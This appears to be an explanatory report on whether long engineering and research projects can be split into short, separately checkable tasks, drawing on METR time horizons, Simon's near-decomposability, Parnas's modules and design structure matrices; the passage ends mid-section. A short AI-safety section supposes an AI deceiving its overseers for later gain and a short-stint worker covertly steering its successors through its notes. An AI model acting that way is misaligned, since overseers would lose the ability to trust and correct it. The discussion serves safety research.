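# Whether long research and engineering projects can be split into short, separately checkable tasks

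## What it means for a long project to split into short pieces

Task decomposition means dividing a large piece of work into smaller ones that separate workers can do. Software companies, laboratories and design offices all do this, usually with staff who stay for months or years and remember much of the project. AI safety researchers have taken an interest in a more extreme version, which would cut a project that takes a skilled person months into tasks of an hour or a day and give each to a worker who then leaves for good.

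A competent team might spend a year or more building a compiler, the program that translates code in a language such as C into instructions a processor can run. One stage of the compiler breaks the source text into words and symbols, another works out the grammar, others look for ways to make the program faster, and the last emits the processor's instructions. Most of the later stages read a shared format called the intermediate representation. If the whole staff changed every evening, Tuesday's team would have Monday's files, notes and test results, but could not ask Monday's team about them.

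Splitting would do little harm to some of the work. A routine that turns the text "3.14" into the nearest number the machine can store has a known right answer for every input, and a newcomer can write and test it in a morning. Splitting would do more harm to the design of the intermediate representation, because the designer has to guess what stages that don't exist yet will need. Whether the guess was good becomes clear only weeks later, when somebody tries to write an optimisation and finds that the format discards a fact it depends on. By then the designer has left and the reasons for the design have been lost.

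A short-horizon worker is a person or AI model that works on a project for a brief, bounded time and then leaves it for good. A subtask is a piece of the project that goes to one worker, with its own instructions and its own finished product. It is self-contained if the worker can solve it without knowing the larger project, and independently checkable if somebody can judge the result right or wrong without waiting for the whole project. The number-reading routine is both, but a subtask can have one property without the other. "Find out why the compiled operating system crashes at start-up" is easy to check, since the machine either starts or does not, but it may require understanding every stage of the compiler. Writing clear error messages from a list of possible errors takes no knowledge of the compiler's insides, but nobody can tell whether the messages help until programmers use the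 compiler.

Checks also differ in how much they catch. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark in which AI models repair faults in real open-source programs and an automatic grader marks the repairs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compared that grader with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a program. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs that passed the grader. METR did not attribute this to a basic limit of the models, which might do better with human feedback. But the result shows that a subtask can have a convenient check that doesn't test whether the work meets the standard that matters.

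Hidden context is knowledge that a project needs but that nobody has written down where the next worker will see it. A commenter under Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), an essay on comparing AI systems with humans who have limited time, gave an example from the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling, the commenter had built up a private set of concepts for the device. If somebody then suggested a laser with lower peak power, the commenter could immediately see the good and bad consequences and possible remedies. Design files would record the current numbers, but probably not this understanding.

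### Three questions that people run together

In one sense, nearly every long project splits into short pieces, because once finished it can be described as a series of them. The history of a program is a list of mostly small changes, and a month at work is a series of about twenty working days. Ngo relies partly on this kind of fact to argue that an AI able to beat experts at any one-year task could do more or less everything. Ngo writes that longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can "almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context", but grants that the full context often helps humans. A reader can now check that proof lemma by lemma, but Andrew Wiles spent about seven years finding out which lemmas it needed.

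Whether anyone can name the pieces in advance is a separate question, because a worker who could do every piece might still be unable to list them. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed (weakly, by the reader's own account) that most tasks would divide into eight-hour tasks. The reader reasoned that an orchestrator, a coordinator that hands out the work, could then cut a project of any length into chunks of that size. This moves the difficulty to the orchestrator. If it stays for the whole project, one member of the team still has a long horizon. If it is also replaced after eight hours, the whole plan has to be written down, and each new orchestrator must revise a plan it did not see being made.

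Changing the staff every evening adds labour, because workers must catch up each morning, write notes each afternoon, and correct mistakes made by people who did not know something. A project might succeed with twice the normal labour, might need fifty times as much, or might fail however much is used. If it needs twice as much, a supply of cheap AI workers makes the scheme attractive. If it needs fifty times as much, its appeal depends on how cheap they are. An argument that shows only that the work consists of small steps does not address this extra labour, and usually does not address the planning problem either.

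### Why AI safety researchers ask

A myopic system has no goals beyond its present task. It may be easier to trust than a system with longer-term goals, because an AI that deceives its overseers would normally do so to gain something later. Relying on myopic systems means giving up whatever work they cannot do. That matters little if the amount is small, but if it includes a large part of research and engineering, developers will be under pressure to build systems with longer-term goals.

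How far a long project can be split determines only whether the work permits short stints, not whether the workers have short aims. A worker who stays an hour may care what happens in ten years, and could use its notes to steer its successors. Workers who each care only about their own hour may still carry out a plan that spans years, if the plan is in the documents they inherit.

Splitting projects also matters for a more practical reason. Ngo points out that training an AI on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers get less data from it. AIs may therefore become good at short tasks well before long ones, and anyone who can assemble large projects from short tasks could use AI for those projects sooner.

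Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes the hopeful view that many AI services can jointly carry out research and development, each completing a bounded task in bounded time, with no single system pursuing the whole. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found it absurd to think that automating every one-second task would automate the economy, because tasks that short depend heavily on context and it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit or blame for a result.

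Epoch AI's example concerns seconds, while Ngo's longest pieces last a year. The disagreement is about the hours, days and weeks in between, and discussing it requires some way to measure how long a task is.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as new models appear, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent here is an AI model that acts in repeated steps with tools such as a code editor. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while being timed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the fitted odds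 of success are about (*h*/*t*)^β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so the odds are even when *t* = *h*. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long agents take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. The best models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and Epoch AI noted that their 80% horizon was about fifteen minutes. The odds of success therefore rise from even to four to one when the task length falls to a quarter, which puts β near 1. The same curve then predicts 99% success only on tasks of under a minute, though that is a shaky extrapolation. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors has since written on METR's site that measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks in every band of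 length, far more than the suite contains.

GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it does not have an even chance of success on every task near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Handing a failed subtask to a fresh copy of the same model therefore helps only on that inconsistent third.

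METR picks tasks that are self-contained, well specified and automatically scorable, and that cannot be trivially split into smaller ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier attempts. A model's score on these tasks therefore indicates how long a stretch of connected work it can manage alone. It does not establish whether a year-long project consists of such stretches, or whether anyone could join them up.

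The biggest omission is prior knowledge of the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment from METR's original paper that compared AI models, outside professionals and the usual maintainers of a METR code repository on problems from that repository. The models did about as well as the benchmark would predict when measured against the outsiders, but the outsiders were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. Part of that gap may be skill, though much of it is presumably context the outsiders lacked.

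The tasks also leave out other people. The METR author observes that most months-long human work requires collaboration, but no task in the suite involves a conversation with a human over several turns. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could stand in for an employee who gets a manager's feedback, or for one who gets none. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) also objects that a task can be scored automatically only if somebody knows beforehand what a solution looks like, and for many problems the difficulty is that nobody does. This objection is fair for research in particular, but weaker for the compiler, because a large body of existing C programs supplies much of the standard for judging it.

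The estimates are also imprecise for long tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. That limit is two working days, much shorter than the projects at issue.

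### The decomposed time horizon

An online exchange in 2026 produced a direct measure of how far a task can be split. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reported that AI agents could often do software engineering that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. He estimated that the agents' time horizon on such tasks was about twenty times their horizon on METR's suite. A commenter replied that these tasks might not be long in the sense that matters. The commenter argued that if AI labour is unlimited, it is better to ask for what *T* an unlimited supply of humans could do the job if each of them spent only *T* hours on it.

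The commenter's main example was rewriting an existing program, with the original and a set of tests available. A newcomer picks one failing test, looks at how the original behaves, writes the missing part, and runs the other tests to check that nothing else broke. People with a few days each could advance such a project in a moderate number of steps. Hunting for security holes also splits well, since different people can look in different places and later arrivals can follow up promising leads. On this view, a project that would occupy one person for a year might have a *T* of a few days or a week. The commenter expected such a team to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and to leave code that was hard to maintain, and saw roughly the same faults in the agents' work.

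The decomposed time horizon of a project is the shortest time *T* for which a supply of workers who each leave after *T* could still complete it. Greenblatt broadly agreed with the idea but capped total labour at about 100 times what the task normally requires. With unlimited labour the measure breaks down, because enough people trying things at random will eventually hit on any answer they can recognise. In Greenblatt's version for AI, a system has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team of humans who each get one week, within the same labour cap.

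A toy model helps to see what the number depends on. Say that a project takes *W* hours for somebody who knows it, and that every newcomer spends *r* hours reading in before doing anything useful. Each stint then yields *T* − *r* useful hours, and the total labour is

*W* × *T* / (*T* − *r*).

With *r* at four hours and a working day of eight, the project takes twice the normal labour. It reaches the cap of 100 times only when *T* falls to about 1.01 *r*, so in this model the decomposed horizon is roughly the reading-in time. Suppose a repair in METR's repository takes a maintainer one hour and reading in explains all of the outsiders' delay. Then *r* lies between 4 and 17 hours. Workers who each stayed for one day could keep the repository going if *r* were near 4 hours, but if it were near 17, their day would end before they finished reading in. For the lidar, *r* was a month or two, about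 as long as the design work itself. The model favours splitting because it assumes that a newcomer can always recover what the last worker knew by reading for long enough.

Human stints may be a poor guide to AI ones, as Greenblatt noted. Models already take in complex material much faster than people do if it is written reasonably clearly, and they may become unusually good at leaving notes for one another. Where everything is written down, *r* for an AI could be minutes, but reading fast doesn't help with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

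The cap of 100 is also far looser than most budgets. Greenblatt was mainly interested in AI work that costs between 1% and 100% of the human labour it replaces, and the commenter agreed that in this range the question is how much the work slows down at each size of piece. The commenter guessed that work on easily checked software would not slow down very much, even with fairly short stints. The commenter was more pessimistic about factored cognition, the attempt to solve hard problems by giving self-contained questions to separate workers, where the stints are much shorter and the problems harder to divide.

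Greenblatt thought that an AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary 50% horizon of a week would matter much less. He was "pretty uncertain" how much such heavily divided work could achieve on the tasks that matter. The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, perhaps even at the horizons of early 2026, given broader training and plenty of tedious engineering. In that case, AI would speed up easily divided work the most, people would stay closely involved until late in the process, and the systems' own aims would probably be less of a worry early on.

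## Simon's theory of nearly separable systems and ill-structured problems

The less the rest of a project affects one piece of it, the faster a newcomer can learn enough to work on that piece. Herbert Simon, a social scientist and a founder of AI research, gave the classic account of why complex things so often come in pieces that people can understand one at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems are very often hierarchies. He meant only that they consist of parts that in turn consist of smaller parts, as a book consists of chapters, paragraphs and sentences, whether or not anyone is in charge.

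### The two watchmakers

Simon's explanation begins with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora fits ten parts together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

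Suppose the phone rings during one placement in a hundred, so that each placement succeeds with probability *q* = 0.99. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of placements needed to get *n* parts together in a row. The watchmaker first has to reach *n* − 1 parts and then place one more, and with probability 1 − *q* a call comes at that moment and sends him back to nothing. So

*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *q*) × *E*(*n*),

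and, starting from *E*(0) = 0, this works out to

*E*(*n*) = (*q*^−*n* − 1) / (1 − *q*).

A ten-part assembly takes about 10.6 placements on average. Hora has 111 assemblies to make (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 placements. Tempus needs 2,316,257, or 1,973 times as many. These figures come from Saltzer (1996), *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an engineering course at MIT.

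Simon put the ratio of Tempus's labour to Hora's at about 4,000, and he kept that figure in his later book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, as the extract in Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016) shows. He multiplied three factors. Tempus makes about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly, loses 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against five), and has one assembly to finish where Hora has 111. Multiplying attempts by the loss per interruption works for Tempus, because a call interrupts nearly every attempt he makes, but not for Hora, who completes nine attempts in ten and places ten parts in each of those. Simon in effect counts only about five and a half placements for each of Hora's ten-part assemblies. Correcting this roughly doubles Hora's labour and halves the ratio.

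The assumed 1% chance of interruption affects the result much more than the slip does. If a call interrupts one placement in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora 1,116, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. With no calls, Tempus is faster, needing 1,000 placements to Hora's 1,110, because joining subassemblies is extra work. Stable subassemblies save an enormous amount of work when interruptions come much more often than finished products.

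In a project staffed by short-horizon workers, each worker's departure interrupts the work as the phone calls do in Simon's parable. If every watchmaker left after exactly 100 placements, a line of workers using Tempus's method would never finish a watch, while a line using Hora's would lose nothing. The result depends on whether a half-finished piece survives the departure. A program's files survive, but the lidar designer's private concepts would not have.

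Simon thought that solving a problem resembles building a watch, with recognisable progress playing the same role as stable subassemblies. He imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Ten thieves who never met could open the faulty safe by setting one dial each. Having separate dials helps the thieves only if the clicks let them check each dial independently.

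### Near-decomposability

Few real systems have parts as independent as the dials. Simon introduced the idea of near-decomposability to describe the usual case, in which the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact weakly, but not negligibly, with each other. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If the temperature is uneven at first, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

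In a made-up example, rooms A and B each contain two cubicles. Each entry in the matrix is the number of degrees per hour that one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's for each degree of difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries in the matrix are in blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is small. Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 10 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 6. With these rates, a difference within a room halves every 21 minutes, and the difference between the two rooms' averages halves every 17 hours. After two hours, A's cubicles are at 19.8 and 19.4 degrees and B's are at 10.5 and 10.3. After three days, the rooms still differ by about half a degree.

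Simon described such systems in two propositions. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Room A's average, for example, moved by less than half a degree in those two hours. In the long run, each part is affected by the others only through their aggregate behavior. If room B had started at 18 and 2 degrees instead of 14 and 6, its average would have been the same, and room A would have behaved the same way.

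A worker who sees only room A therefore needs just one reading from next door for a two-hour stint, and can treat it as fixed. Short stints suit such a system better than long ones, since the parts have less time to affect each other. But someone has to keep updating that reading. A worker who ignores the flow between the rooms misjudges the gap between them by about 8% after two hours. If a dozen workers in a row all rely on the first reading, the error grows to more than 60%, although none of them made a noticeable mistake.

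Simon remarked on something similar in organisations, where people generally believe that executives plan further ahead the higher they stand. People near the top handle the slow interactions between departments, while people lower down handle fast ones. In a project made of short stints, the slow interactions fall to the orchestrator. That job could also be divided if the state of the other parts could always be summarised as a number that any newcomer could read, but it is harder to see what number would show how well the intermediate representation continues to work.

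Heat is also an easy case for Simon's theory, because temperatures average out. Watson and Pollack point out in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that two parts can have few connections and still affect each other strongly. Much of an engine's internal detail doesn't matter to the rest of the car, but what passes between the two is essential. Software has many such links. For example, two compiler stages may share only a convention about which register holds a function's result, but if only one stage changes it, nearly every program the compiler produces will fail. Paul Cilliers made a related objection in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*. He called the assumption that links across the hierarchy matter little "a little optimistic", because those links are nonlinear.

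Watson and Pollack still find a use for modules. In their example, a network of genes that switch each other on and off, the most stable state of each module depends strongly on the state of the rest. Improvement by small steps has trouble bringing such modules into agreement, but in some circumstances evolution can do it easily by swapping whole adapted modules between individuals. A project might do the equivalent by keeping several finished versions of each part and trying them in combination. That would take a lot of labour but not much memory, which roughly matches what a large supply of short-horizon workers can provide.

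### Problems that get their structure along the way

In design work, unlike with the watch, the safe and the building, the parts do not exist yet, and the worker may not know what they will be. Simon (1973) addressed this case in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He described a well-structured problem as one with a definite test for proposed solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent every state and move that may come up, and the computation must be practicable. These criteria are matters of degree, and he thought a formal definition was impossible. He thought that even chess, with its fixed rules, was well structured for a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

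Simon's main example is an architect who designs a house without using a standard plan. The client supplies a family size and a budget, which Simon says the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. No definite test tells the architect whether a design is right. Nobody can list all the possible structures and materials in advance, and Simon mentions camel hides and ice as examples of materials. The finished building will also behave in ways that the drawings don't predict. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, presumably unintentionally.

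The architect divides the design of the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. Working on each part reminds the architect of requirements that nobody stated at the outset. Starting on the heating, for example, brings to mind an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, the coldest weather to expect, and the rate at which the walls lose heat. By then, designing the heating is nearly a textbook calculation. So at any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, even though the design as a whole is ill-structured.

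Simon worried that solutions to "particular subproblems are apt to be disturbed or undone" later, when the architect turns to something else and has forgotten the reasons for the earlier choices. The architect may, for instance, size the boiler for modest windows and enlarge the windows two months later for the view. The finished house can then violate a requirement that the earlier design met, without the architect noticing. The architect may also never think of some requirements.

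Simon thought that professional training reduces the danger. Architects learn to divide the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible, and to settle early the matters that constrain everything else, such as the general style. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Whoever orders the subtasks is therefore making design choices, and the workers who receive the subtasks may not know that anyone made them.

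An organisation can do for a large design what the architect's memory does for a house. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, armour and range. The naval constructors drew up an approximate hull, the engineers and gunnery experts placed their machinery in it, and the specialists in torpedoes, signals and navigation followed. Towards the end, it generally became clear that the requirements overlapped and the ship could not meet them all. About fourteen departments settled the compromises at round-table conferences. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, and no one expert had to master them all.

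The battleship is a good precedent for splitting work among people who each see only a part, but a poor one when those people leave before the work is done. The Director of Torpedoes was at the conference and could explain what the ship would lose if the torpedo tubes moved. If he had left after a week, the others would have had his drawings but would have had to guess which dimensions he could give up. Simon's scheme also needs a memory that brings up the right fact when it becomes relevant. A note about the boiler can sit in a file for years, and nobody may think to look at it when the windows change.

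Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he expected that AI programs could handle the ill-structured ones with familiar methods and a very large store of knowledge. He was describing a single problem solver that keeps its memory throughout the work. An AI model starting fresh on one task today has most of the handbook knowledge that Simon's architect had to look up, but it lacks the conversation with the client and the reason for the boiler's size.

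### Where to cut

The parts in Simon's examples mostly have obvious boundaries. Software has fewer obvious boundaries, and the same program can be easy or hard to divide depending on where the designer draws them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed this with a program small enough for one good programmer to write in a week or two. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so that "the red house" also yields "red house the" and "house the red". It then prints the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

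The usual design at the time followed the flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes an index of the shifts, a third sorts the index, a fourth prints the result, and a master module calls them in turn. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others, a principle he called information hiding. Only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory, and the other modules get a character by specifying its line, word and position. The shifting and sorting modules also hide their methods. The two versions could be the same program once assembled, since they differ only in how they divide the work among people.

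He then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the flowchart design | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each machine word | Every module | Line storage |
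| Storing the shifts as an index | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

How a program is divided into modules also affects how soon people can work independently. In the flowchart design, the modules share tables, and the groups must work out the table formats together before anyone can get far. In the information-hiding design, the modules connect through a short list of function names and parameters. Parnas thought a reader could understand the flowchart version only as a whole, though he called this judgement subjective. In the toy model, the information-hiding design reduces the reading-in time *r* without making the program smaller.

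The case is small, and Parnas argued from the code without timing any programmers. He did report a second project, a translator for a simple programming notation. By hiding decisions such as how to represent registers, his group found a division that served both a compiler and several kinds of interpreter (a program that runs code directly without translating it first). He wrote that the classical division into a syntax recogniser, a code generator and so on would not have worked for both. The compiler at the start of this report has that classical division, so some of the coupling between its parts may come from how people usually divide compilers.

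Parnas noted that the calls between modules would make his information-hiding version slower unless special tools removed them. The larger difficulty is that he advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, which requires knowing what belongs on the list. Parnas made a mistake even in his own example. He specified that the shifting module would deliver the shifts in a certain order, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted, and in hindsight he called this a design error. If that can happen in a two-week program that its author had used for teaching, a designer of something new should expect to draw some boundaries in the wrong place. In research, the aim itself can change midway, which changes the list.

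### Objections and replies

Simon gives Hora a watch design that already divides into stable subassemblies. Watson and Pollack note that neither watchmaker has to search, because each already knows the correct assembly. The count of 1,174 placements leaves out the labour of inventing a watch that divides into stable groups of ten, which for a new product may be most of the work. Opening the safe does require a search, but the correct setting of each dial doesn't depend on the others. Watson and Pollack imagine a bigger lock that also gives a louder click when a group of ten dials is right, and show that the louder click would save no trials. A real project requires both a search and parts that fit together, while each of Simon's examples has only one of the two.

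Simon's partial reply was that his argument about evolution doesn't require a designer. Parts meet at random, most combinations fall apart, and the stable ones last long enough to become building blocks. He told readers not to take the numbers seriously, but thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. His reply works better for evolution than for projects, because evolution had billions of years and didn't need to produce any particular organism, whereas a project has a deadline and a specification.

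One argument against hierarchy that Saltzer says Simon left out is that the correct way to divide a system may be hidden among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. Even ten functions can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, simulated managers of limited foresight who try to discover which activities belong together while also improving the activities themselves. The managers' success depended heavily on the pattern of interactions, especially on whether it was hierarchical, with some decisions constraining others below them. Designers can therefore find good divisions by trial where they exist, at least in a simulation, but reorganising will not make a tangled problem separable.

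Simon himself raised a serious doubt about his theory. If important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchical, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because nobody could remember or compute all their interactions. The world may look nearly decomposable because people notice and study the parts of it that are. Simon did not settle whether the world is hierarchical or only looks that way. But he thought at least half the truth lay in the evolutionary argument that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to arise.

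Simon later tried to strengthen that half in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), which argued that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under mutation and natural selection. However, an abstract from the ISHPSSB (2001) meeting, a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, describes simulations by other modellers in which selection linked elements across the whole organism that had seemed unrelated.

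The history of computing offers some independent support. Saltzer observes that early file systems and network names were flat lists, and that engineers added hierarchies as the lists grew. Hierarchical names also let an organisation delegate. Whoever manages the names ending in "mit.edu" can assign new ones without asking anyone else, so the task is highly separable. Saltzer also gives counterexamples, such as the weather. He thinks it is not hierarchical, and that meteorologists model it that way only because they could not handle it otherwise.

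Saltzer also suggests that some new systems come straight from their inventors' heads, so pressure towards hierarchy has not yet shaped them. If that is right, short-horizon workers should find it easier to maintain and extend an old, much-revised product than to design the first of its kind. Simon's matrix makes this claim testable, because an engineer can fill in the entries for a real product by recording which parts force changes in which others.

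## Design tasks that depend on each other and force rework

Engineers can use a design structure matrix to record which parts of a product force changes in which others. Steward (1981), in *The design structure system*, proposed the method for projects whose tasks depend on each other in circles. The usual planning method, a critical-path chart, orders tasks by which must finish before others can start, so it fails when two tasks each need the other's result. Planners then have to decide which result to estimate first and in what order to work through the tasks.

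The matrix has one row and one column for each task, in the same order. A mark means that the task in that row needs the output of the task in that column. Here are five tasks from a much simplified compiler, in arbitrary order. "Format" is the intermediate representation that the later stages share.

| | Generator | Optimiser | Parser | Format | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | – | | | × | |
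| Optimiser | | – | | × | |
| Parser | | | – | | × |
| Format | | × | | – | × |
| Features | | | | | – |

A mark to the right of the diagonal means that a task needs something from a task further down the list. This list has four such marks, but putting the tasks in a better order leaves only one.

| | Features | Parser | Format | Optimiser | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | – | | | | |
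| Parser | × | – | | | |
| Format | × | | – | × | |
| Optimiser | | | × | – | |
| Generator | | | × | | – |

The list of language features comes first. One worker can then write the parser while others work on the format, since neither task needs the other. The code generator follows the format. No reordering removes the last mark, because the format depends on which facts the optimiser will use, and the optimiser depends on the format.

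*A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) reports that matrices from real projects rarely sort completely. Sorting usually leaves several blocks of mutually dependent tasks along the diagonal, like the rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building. To start work on a block, somebody has to guess a missing input, and choosing which input to guess takes detailed knowledge of the subject.

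Drawing the matrix also takes knowledge of the whole process. Eppinger and colleagues found that an engineer or manager with that knowledge needs about a month to chart some 50 interacting tasks. When they charted the design of a brake system at General Motors, many of the engineers asked for a copy, because nobody had drawn the whole process before. A project staffed by short-horizon workers would therefore need someone who understands the whole process at the start, though workers who joined later could read the finished chart quickly.

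### How much work a loop creates

Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, replaced the marks with numbers. Each entry in their matrix *A* is the share of one task that has to be redone after another task is done in full. Suppose that writing the optimiser makes 40% of the format obsolete, designing the format makes 50% of the optimiser obsolete, and each task takes one unit of work the first time. After the first pass, the format needs 0.4 units of rework and the optimiser 0.5. That rework creates another 0.2 units for each, then 0.08 and 0.1, and so on. The total is about 3.6 units instead of two. If the shares are 90% and 80%, the total is about 13.

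For any number of tasks, let *u* be the list of first-pass amounts of work. The total is

*u* + *Au* + *A*²*u* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *u*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of *A* is below 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which the outstanding work eventually shrinks or grows with each pass. For two tasks it is the square root of the product of the two shares, so it is 0.45 in the mild case and 0.85 in the severe one. If it exceeds 1, every round of fixes creates more work than it clears. Smith and Eppinger took this to mean that the specification has no feasible solution or that the designers refuse to compromise, and their remedy was to abandon the project or restructure it.

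Several moderate dependencies between tasks can add up to a lot of rework. In their example of a camera, the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism affect each other, but no task forces more than half of another to be redone. The four tasks still take 12.5 units of work, instead of the four they would take if each were done once, and the designers in effect design the viewfinder 3.8 times.

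Cutting a project into smaller pieces can increase rework. If a project has five one-unit tasks, and doing any one of them forces 10% of each of the others to be redone, the largest eigenvalue is 0.4 and the total work is 8.3 units. If each task is then cut in half, each half has half the old influence, so it forces 5% of each half of the other tasks to be redone. But the halves of a task also affect each other, and a single worker would have settled those conflicts along the way. If each half forces 10% of its partner to be redone, the total rises only to 10 units. If it forces 50%, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and the total is 50 units. The project and the number of workers are the same, and the sixfold growth from 8.3 units comes entirely from cutting the tasks in the wrong place.

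Giving each pass of a loop to a new worker is also inefficient because the later passes are small. Suppose the format and the optimiser each take 40 hours the first time. With the milder shares, the optimiser then needs 20 hours of rework, followed by passes of 8, 4 and 1.6 hours. If each new worker needs four hours to read in, the fourth pass takes as long to prepare for as to carry out. Over five passes on both tasks, reading in adds 40 hours to 142 hours of useful work. If reading in takes 17 hours, the upper end of the estimate for METR's repository, it adds 170 hours. A designer who stayed would need to read in only once.

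### Brakes at General Motors

Smith and Eppinger applied the model to the brake system, which had more than 100 design parameters. Most of them could be settled roughly in order, but 28 formed one large loop. The researchers asked engineers how much each parameter depended on the others and scored the answers 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05 for strong, medium and weak links. The loop converged, and the engineers set each parameter 2.7 times on average. They set the rate at which the car slows 7.2 times and the required pedal force 5.9 times, but the space for the drum barely more than once.

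The eigenvectors, which show how much each parameter contributes to the slowest-settling rework, had two main groups of parameters, one related to stopping distance and the other to heat. The engineers had thought that noise, pulsation and wear controlled the project, and all three are related to heat. Stopping distance took the most passes, but they were quick because General Motors already had a good simulation of it. The passes on heat needed laboratory or road tests and took much longer. After the study, the company began a substantial research effort to model heat in brakes.

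A project can therefore save time by making each pass faster or by needing fewer passes. AI workers clearly speed up each pass, at least when the slow step is thinking or coding rather than waiting for a test rig. To reduce the number of passes, Smith and Eppinger recommended small teams, seating people with linked tasks together, and specifying interfaces properly. A chain of workers who don't know each other can follow only the last recommendation.

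The calculation also assumes that a fixed team works closely together on all the linked tasks at once. Smith and Eppinger wrote that this would probably not hold if organisational or time barriers separated people. The calculation also assumes that the tasks and links are known in advance, which was reasonable for brakes because the technology was mature and the engineers were experienced. Smith and Eppinger left open whether anyone could fill in the matrix reliably for an unfamiliar product.

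### Contacts that the teams did not make

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines what happens when teams whose components depend on each other do not talk. It covers the development of a large jet engine at Pratt & Whitney, which had 54 main components and a team for each. Design experts listed how the components depended on one another for space, forces, heat, material or signals, and the teams reported whom they had gone to for technical information. Because each component had its own team, the researchers could compare a matrix of the dependencies with a matrix of the communication between teams.

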